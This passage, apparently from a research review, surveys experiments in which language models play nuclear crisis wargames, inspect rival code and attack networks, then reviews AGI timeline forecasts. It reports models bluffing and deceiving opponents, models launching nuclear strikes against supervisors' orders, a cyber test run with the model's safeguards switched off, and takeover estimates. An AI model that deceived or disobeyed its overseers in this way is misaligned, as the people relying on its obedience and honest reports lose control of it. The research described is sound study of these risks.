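Changing the instructions can greatly reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking each country to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making the model's answers less random cut the score by up to 48%.

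Elbaum and Panter conclude that it is too early to restrict the use of language models in national security. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that a government can easily get a more cautious adviser. It could presumably get a more aggressive one just as easily. Escalation still increased over the 14 days even with the extra instruction.

### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used much newer models and obtained more alarming results. In its games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

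On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one and disclosed the accident only to that model.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any of them took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

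Threats seldom worked. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from an alert to a strike, the other backed off 25% of the time. The models also misled each other. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis became serious, it usually went further than it had announced. Fearon's theory of war predicts this kind of bluffing.

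GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against the other models, mostly because it showed restraint and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike just before time ran out, and an accident turned the strike into all-out war. The deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. But the result is a good reason not to trust a system just because it looked peaceful in calm conditions, particularly if its government might later tell it that a rival is months away from an unbeatable lead.

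The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions. A large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces on both sides, but a model could still come out ahead by using it. The models could make statements and threats but could not sign agreements that the game would enforce. A person trying to win under these rules might have escalated too, but no humans played for comparison.

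Payne's games are therefore fairly good evidence that current models don't reliably resolve a crisis peacefully when the rules reward escalation. They are weak evidence against the view that superintelligences would settle rather than fight, because that view relies on binding commitments and mutual inspection, which the games didn't include.

The games between copies of the same model are relevant to the plot of *Colossus*, in which rival defence computers join forces. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, and the crises were different, so the contrast may not reflect a real difference between the models. But the Claude game shows that identical systems don't necessarily cooperate when each is playing a hostile leader.

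### One model, three different results

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far more restraint. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI. They asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or the use of conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

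*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for some of the same systems. Nine models advised a fictional country, Alpha, on the last move of what the prompt presented as an academic game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once with no retaliation. In the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every version of the game.

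GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, whatever the language or the state of the game. The first two figures differ partly because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. That is still well below 64%, and game length doesn't explain Touchent's result. GPT-5.2 is most likely giving the kind of answer each prompt seems to require. Jensen and colleagues asked for advice to a real state, while Touchent asked for a winning move in a game.

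It is very hard to predict how an AI system would behave in a real war. No experiment has reproduced one, and a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons doesn't seem to be fixed, so what a researcher measures in a game may not apply elsewhere.

Models often give different answers to the same question. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in policy, since the models sometimes cited a country's own doctrine, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

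Touchent found that language can matter even more. When Alpha was already certain to win without a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched one in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched a strike 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up the harm an attack would do to people without being asked. Touchent didn't test Chinese, which would have been more relevant to a war between American and Chinese systems.

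The scenario assumes that each system acts for its own state or for settled goals. Current models fit this assumption poorly, because the wording of a request can change the goals they appear to have. A superintelligence would probably be more consistent, if only because its developers would have trouble using a system whose apparent goals changed this easily. But greater consistency could make it either more peaceful or more aggressive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in the crisis questions, chose both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model.

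### Do more capable models settle more often?

If intelligence leads to peace, more capable models should already be a little better at avoiding conflict. The evidence so far doesn't show this.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models newer than those Rivera and colleagues tested. In simulations, the models deceived others without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Better reasoning didn't reduce these problems. The disobedience matters for the scenario because a government that believed its AI might ignore an order to hold fire would have a strong reason not to give it weapons.

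Touchent's results for three Claude models show how unclear the relationship is. The table gives the percentage of English runs in which each model launched.

| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable | 90% | 0% | 0% |

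Opus never launched a nuclear strike when it didn't have to, which looks like better judgement than Sonnet's. But when a strike was the only way to win, Opus nearly always launched one and Haiku seldom did. A more capable system may just be better at working out when violence would benefit it. If so, whether superintelligences would fight depends on their situation, as the bargaining model also implies.

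Experiments with repeated games have produced similar results. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Players met many times, so each could punish the other for past betrayals. According to Payne, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did very badly against them, while Anthropic's Claude adapted to whoever it was playing. All three companies make highly capable models, so the differences probably come more from training than from intelligence.

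An experiment may also make a model look less willing to settle than it is by not offering a deal the model would accept. Jensen and colleagues asked their models whether to join arms-control agreements and allowed only two answers, to cooperate or not. Gemini and the Chinese model GLM refused about 70% of the time. The researchers then repeated a small sample of the questions with all eight models and added a "none of the above" option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. A cautious state would want such conditions too, but Payne's game had no way to enforce them.

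### Reading a rival's code

The optimistic view of bargaining between superintelligent systems depends heavily on rivals being able to inspect each other, and researchers can already test a small version of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models read short computer programs and write their own programs to play against them.

The first experiment tested whether models could understand a rival's strategy. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner collected 239 programs that people had written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. To keep the models from relying on helpful names and comments, the researchers also replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The best model, o4-mini, was still right 84% of the time. A much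 smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 66% when it reasoned step by step.

More capable models seem better at one of the skills that peaceful bargaining requires. But a 16% error rate on short programs would be far too high when deciding whether to trust an armed rival.

In the second experiment, a model called Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both sides in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains one point for collecting a coin of its own colour but loses two whenever the other player takes one. Each program received its opponent's code before it played. After every ten-move game, the model could study the opposing program and write a new one. The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped.

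The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest ones lost only moderate amounts to players that tried to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate evolution, with successful types of player becoming more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up either honest or deceptive. In the coin game, the players that cared only about their scores replaced both other types. Players could read each other's code in both games, but this allowed cooperation to last only in the prisoner's dilemma.

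The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied more on their opponents' past behaviour. This makes sense in a ten-round game, since past behaviour is easier to interpret than code. Rival superintelligences might have no such record, because a war between them could end after one round.

The experiment can't show whether more capable models cooperate more, because only one model wrote the programs. It also leaves out the danger that a rival will show one program and run another. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell showed theoretically that even with perfect transparency, some programs that look certain to betray each other will cooperate, while others that look cooperative will not.

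### Machines attacking computer networks

Machines have already fought each other in computer security. In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven automated systems attacked one another's software while finding and repairing flaws in their own, with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a hacking competition against human teams and came last. The systems were specialised tools running in a simplified environment built for the contest. The contest showed that machines could attack and defend at the same time, but because it had fixed rules and a closing time, it couldn't show how such a fight might spread.

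In DARPA's more recent AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in 2025, AI systems found and repaired flaws in widely used software but didn't attack each other. The most impressive recent results are for attack alone. The British government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, one of which requires an attacker to complete 32 steps. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

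By December, models could do much more. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a network whose design had gone through a security review. Unlike the earlier network, it had no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

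The AI Security Institute helped the model by switching off the safeguards that normally stop it from assisting with cyberattacks, and a setup mistake gave it more initial access than intended. A military would also remove the safeguards, so that part of the test is realistic enough. The bigger problem is that Zero Energy had no security team defending it. The institute had already said that its earlier networks lacked active defenders and that attackers faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a war between AI systems, the defender would be looking for the intruder, closing off its routes and perhaps attacking in return.

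The test therefore supports the assumption that AI systems could do serious military damage through computer networks, even well before they become superintelligent. It is much weaker evidence about who would win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, and a network falling in a few hours seems to fit that. But the network's owner could use the same model. If an attack costs $50, a defender can afford to attack its own systems every day and repair whatever flaws the model finds. The important question is whether the defender could repair flaws as fast as the attacker found new ones, which the test can't show because it had no defender.

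Success against one network is also very different from disarming a country. Twelve successes in twelve attempts don't establish near-perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Even with a true rate of 95%, an attacker that had to disable 50 separate military networks at the same moment would have only about an 8% chance of disabling them all, assuming the attempts were independent. A superintelligence might do far better than 95%, but Fearon's doubts about a disarming nuclear strike would apply here too.

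### The Chinese ship

The closest AI is publicly known to have come to causing a clash between the United States and China did not involve a contest between AI systems. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

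The US military almost boarded a Chinese ship after an analyst misidentified its cargo in an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) adds that officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin.

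This is the incident behind Biddle's complaint about neglected dangers. It is a case of people misled by AI, not of AIs at war. It is unclear how much of the error came from the model and how much from the analyst, who might have made the same mistake without it. No machine had authority over the ships or aircraft, and no Chinese AI was involved.

Even so, the incident is relevant to the assumption that AI systems will have military power. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while relying on AI for most of what it knows about an enemy. In this case, officers kept full control of their forces and still nearly boarded a foreign ship because of a false report.

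Stronger AI would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Officials might then check its work less often, and the remaining mistakes would be harder to spot. People can check a ship's cargo without understanding how an AI reached its conclusion. They would have much more trouble checking a superintelligence's warning that a rival system was about to disable their defences, especially if it told them they had only a few hours to act.

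## When researchers expect superintelligence

Surveys give some support to the claim that most AI researchers think superintelligence is decades away, which is a common reason for dismissing a war between such systems. But the surveys are mostly about AI that matches people rather than AI that far exceeds them. Some of the best-known forecasters also moved their dates much closer in the autumn of 2026.

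Forecasters give separate dates for AGI, automated AI research and superintelligence. Automated AI research begins when AI can replace an AI company's human researchers, which could happen before AGI because research needs only some human skills. Superintelligence would probably come last, perhaps months or decades after AGI.

### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In autumn 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading venues responded, about 15% of those contacted. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

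The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It then moved by 13 years in little more than a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The answers depended heavily on the wording. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and it gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. That is almost 70 years after the date for every task, though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Full automation may have seemed harder to this group because it had just considered how soon AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers.

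The 50% date for the "every task" milestone also depended on how the question was asked. It was 2040, 17 years after the survey, when respondents had to name a year for a given probability, and 2057, 34 years after the survey, when they had to give a probability for a given year. A writer can make AGI look close or distant by quoting either 2040 or 2116 from the same survey.

People who think AGI is far off also cite a survey that accompanied a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. The question was about scaling rather than timing, so someone could doubt that scaling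 is enough and still expect a better method within five years.

### AGI forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has much newer figures. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who are exceptionally accurate at predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked about a demanding kind of AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

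The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The headline date therefore leaves out a 20% chance of no agreed AGI this century. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The same method gives about a 20% chance by 2039. (Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, so these figures are rough.)

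People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median forecast was 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Several respondents said their dates would be earlier if the definition didn't include physical work, so an easier definition probably doesn't explain why their forecast was 17 years earlier than the expert panel's.

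Selection explains some of the gap. As one commenter on the survey pointed out, people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that academic surveys may also be skewed by including too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

Forecasts on platforms where anyone can make predictions are closer to those of the safety leaders. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus in February 2026 was also 2033. The median there was 50 years away in 2020, but the forecast date moved two years later in the year to February 2026. *Timeline*, a personal compilation updated in June 2026, gives a median of 2031 for several platforms combined, with an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and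 2043.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Milestone | 50% date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Spring 2026 | Non-physical work, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | Not given |
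| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Over 90% of jobs | 2033 | Half of the answers between 2031 and 2036 |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | February 2026 | The platform's own four-part test | 2033 | 25% by 2029 |

The safety leaders' range shows how much 59 people disagreed about the 50% date, so it could be narrow even if none of them was confident. The experts' range instead shows how unsure a typical panellist was.

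The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is also widely quoted as giving a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panellists would later choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

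### When AI might do the research

The date when AI can automate AI research matters more to the scenario than the date when it can do every office job, because automated research could start an intelligence explosion. Most of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a similar path to that automation. AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally complete whole cycles of research by itself. The researchers disagreed widely about when this would happen and how fast.

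The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, publishes the most detailed dates. One of its milestones is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for this as mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, were about mid-2029 and mid-2033, respectively.

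In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a simple way to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. Let s be the number of times faster that engineers write software with AI than without it. If AI is useless, s is 1, so s − 1 measures what AI adds. Kokotajlo estimated that s was 2, that s − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an s of about 20. After t months,

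s − 1 = 2^(t/5),

which reaches 19 after about 21 months, in May 2028.

The inputs are uncertain. A study by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that AI made engineers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about 4 times. Starting the forecast with a speedup of 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by about a year, and a doubling time of ten months would delay it to early 2030. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all the methods and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

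The people who made these estimates soon thought them too cautious. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) responded to a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues, who wrote the update, now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

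The update concerns AI research, not superintelligence, and assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress much. The forecasters published it in a hurry and warned that it might contain errors. It relies heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, and the low end of METR's range would imply a much smaller change.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Doubling a success rate in seven months is impressive, but tasks that take a few hours are much easier than a research project that takes a year.

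METR also found faster progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), it analysed how well OpenAI's models predicted the company's own code. The models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is good evidence that pretraining still has room to improve, though nobody knows exactly how much better at research a model becomes when its predictions improve.

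### Dates for superintelligence itself

Forecasts of superintelligence are much rarer than forecasts of AGI. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how soon AI would become vastly better than humans once it could do every task. The median researcher gave a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within 30. If machines could do every task in 2047, the chance of superintelligence would be 10% by 2049 and 60% by 2077. Researchers had given nearly the same answers in 2016, so they had moved their dates for AGI without expecting faster progress from AGI to superintelligence.

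Other forecasters have also been cautious about how fast AI will improve. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave only an 18% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two, even if it could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate suggests that one company may already be part of the way to that pace, without AI that is known to outperform researchers on such projects.

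People with early median dates can still be very unsure, so a single year can be a poor summary of their views. According to a comment on the survey of AI safety leaders, in January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. Both forecasts are older than the November update.

### Why some still expect decades

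One reason to expect a long wait is that AI's abilities are uneven. AGI needs all the important abilities, so the weakest ones determine when it arrives. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists several weaknesses found by the AAAI panel. AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't keep learning after training, lacked a human-like memory of past events, and were poor at reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, before AI agents could work for days at a time, so its point about planning is weaker now. But OpenAI's figures show that abilities are still uneven, even within AI research. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

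Another reason is that the tests on which AI improves fastest leave out much of what makes work difficult. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that one leading test of AI research gives models tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real researchers work with millions of lines of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that researchers' goals are often ambiguous and that they can wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. If success takes months to measure, an AI can't learn from thousands of attempts in a day. Kapoor and his colleagues emphasise the resulting gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

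Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil and Lifland disagree more about what test scores mean than about how quickly they will rise, so a perfect score on a programming test would do little to settle the argument.

Shortages could also slow progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect the computing power used for training and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly than before. Data may also be scarce. An AI company can produce unlimited practice problems in mathematics, but it can't easily produce a thousand realistic examples of running a hospital for ten years. Lifland thinks that accounting for data properly would push the forecast a bit later, mainly if artificial data turn out to be unreliable.

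These are good reasons to expect a delay, but it is harder to justify a date like 2050 from them. The strongest argument that AGI is decades away is that it might need several discoveries nobody has made yet. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether automated research could make those discoveries sooner.

### How earlier forecasts have done

AI has reached some milestones much earlier than experts expected. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. About a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. AI helped to prove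 the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

A success in 2026 is consistent with a 60% forecast of success by 2040. It is stronger evidence against the views of the sceptical quarter and against the 2023 forecast, which gave only a small chance of success within three years. Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence about progress on open-ended work.

Experts also tend to underestimate the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In spring 2026 the expert panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already manage 3.1 hours.

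Forecasters who expect rapid progress have a mixed record. In a survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people predicted how AI would perform in 2025, and half of them expected AI to be able to do every task by 2030. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test and about 7 points too high on a test of fixing real software. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

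People in that survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores about as well as those who expected it later, so accuracy on those scores isn't much evidence of being right about when AGI will arrive.

Events have so far moved more slowly than in AI 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the story's pace, so a year in the story took about 18 months in reality. In August the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The story was nearly right about how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones. But by mid-2026 China had not merged its AI companies' work into one national project, and American laboratories had not become as secure as they do in the story. Some delay was to be expected, because at publication one of its authors described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing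 AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

An essay on Second Thoughts pointed out that one measure was far behind the average pace: by the forecasters' own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as the story had predicted. The forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's prediction. METR's November estimate then put the research speed-up five months ahead of schedule. Research may have accelerated that quickly, but such a large reversal also suggests that people are still poor at measuring the speed-up, and that the next estimate could move just as far in the other direction.

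Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI have become much earlier over several years, though both have also moved later at times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, reaching December 2030 in January 2026, and moved earlier again in April. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2035 by January 2026.

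### Who still thinks it is far off

In spring 2026, many experts still thought AGI was more than 20 years away, and superintelligence would presumably take longer. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought so, as did the median superforecaster once the chance of no AGI this century is included. Many academics probably agree, since most of those in the AAAI survey doubted that current methods would be enough to reach AGI, though the survey didn't ask for a date. Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about superintelligence.

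Most AI safety researchers expect AGI fairly soon. Of 59 leaders in the field, none put the date by which AGI is 50% likely later than 2045, and 73% put it no later than 2035. People who forecast AI progress full-time, or who work at companies building AI, also tend to expect early dates. They see the newest systems first, which is an advantage, but many chose their jobs because they already expected AGI soon.

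The expert panel answered before METR's estimate for Anthropic and the autumn's mathematical proofs, so its views may have changed since. They had been changing slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity.

Some individuals have changed their views much faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel had previously argued that AI was becoming impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predicted. Christiano, who once thought it unlikely that a small team could outcompete the rest of the world, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many people the new evidence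 hadn't persuaded.

As of spring 2026, many researchers still thought superintelligence was far off, but others disagreed, and even those who expected a long wait were seldom sure of it. The median expert's answers imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI before 2040, which is high enough for a defence ministry to plan for.

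## Why such a war is hard to predict

People who call this scenario speculative may mean that there is no direct evidence about it, that it is unlikely, or that predictions about it can't be checked. Any one of these can be true without the others. A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but anyone can calculate the odds and check the result within a week. There is no direct evidence about all-out nuclear war between two states, because none has happened, yet Rendall and colleagues call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. If someone rolls a die in a sealed box and destroys it before anyone looks, it probably didn't land on six, but nobody can check.

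A war between superintelligences is speculative because there is no direct evidence about one. The nearest substitute is games between language models, and none of the players was a superintelligence. This lack of evidence is a reason to be unsure, not a reason to think such a war unlikely, so it counts against a confident estimate of 1% as well as a confident estimate of 90%.

Weather forecasters can test their predictions every day, but a forecast of war by a given date gets only one test, which can't settle much. Suppose one forecaster gives war a 60% chance by 2050 and another gives it 20%. A war by then would favour the first forecaster by three to one, while the absence of one would favour the second by two to one.

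### Multiplying the assumptions

The scenario needs five things to be true. Somebody builds superintelligence, a second state has it at about the same time, both systems hold military power, each acts for its own state or for goals that clash with the other's, and they fight instead of settling. Suppose each has a 50% chance, given that the ones before it are true. The chance of all five is then

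0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%.

Suppose such a war requires five independent conditions. If each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. The second result is about ten times the first, yet for most of the five conditions it would be hard to prove either estimate wrong.

The estimate also depends on how many assumptions a critic divides the scenario into. If a critic splits each of the five assumptions into two and gives all ten parts an 80% chance, the result falls from 33% to 11%, even though the scenario is the same. Each part should have a chance of about 89%, but it is easy to forget to raise the figures after splitting the assumptions.

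These calculations are also wrong if people estimate the probability of each assumption separately, because the assumptions affect one another. Suppose the world is equally likely to be heading for fast AI progress and deep hostility, where each of the five assumptions is 90% likely, or for a calmer future, where each is 10% likely. Somebody who couldn't tell which would give each assumption 50%, and multiplying those figures gives a 3% chance that all five are true. The correct figure is about 30%, because the assumptions tend to be true together.

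Conditions that make one assumption more likely can also make another less likely. For example, an intelligence explosion might give somebody a 90% chance of building superintelligence soon but a second state only a 10% chance of keeping up, while without an explosion those chances might be 10% and 90%. If an explosion is as likely as not, each assumption has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 9%, not the 25% found by multiplying 50% by 50%.

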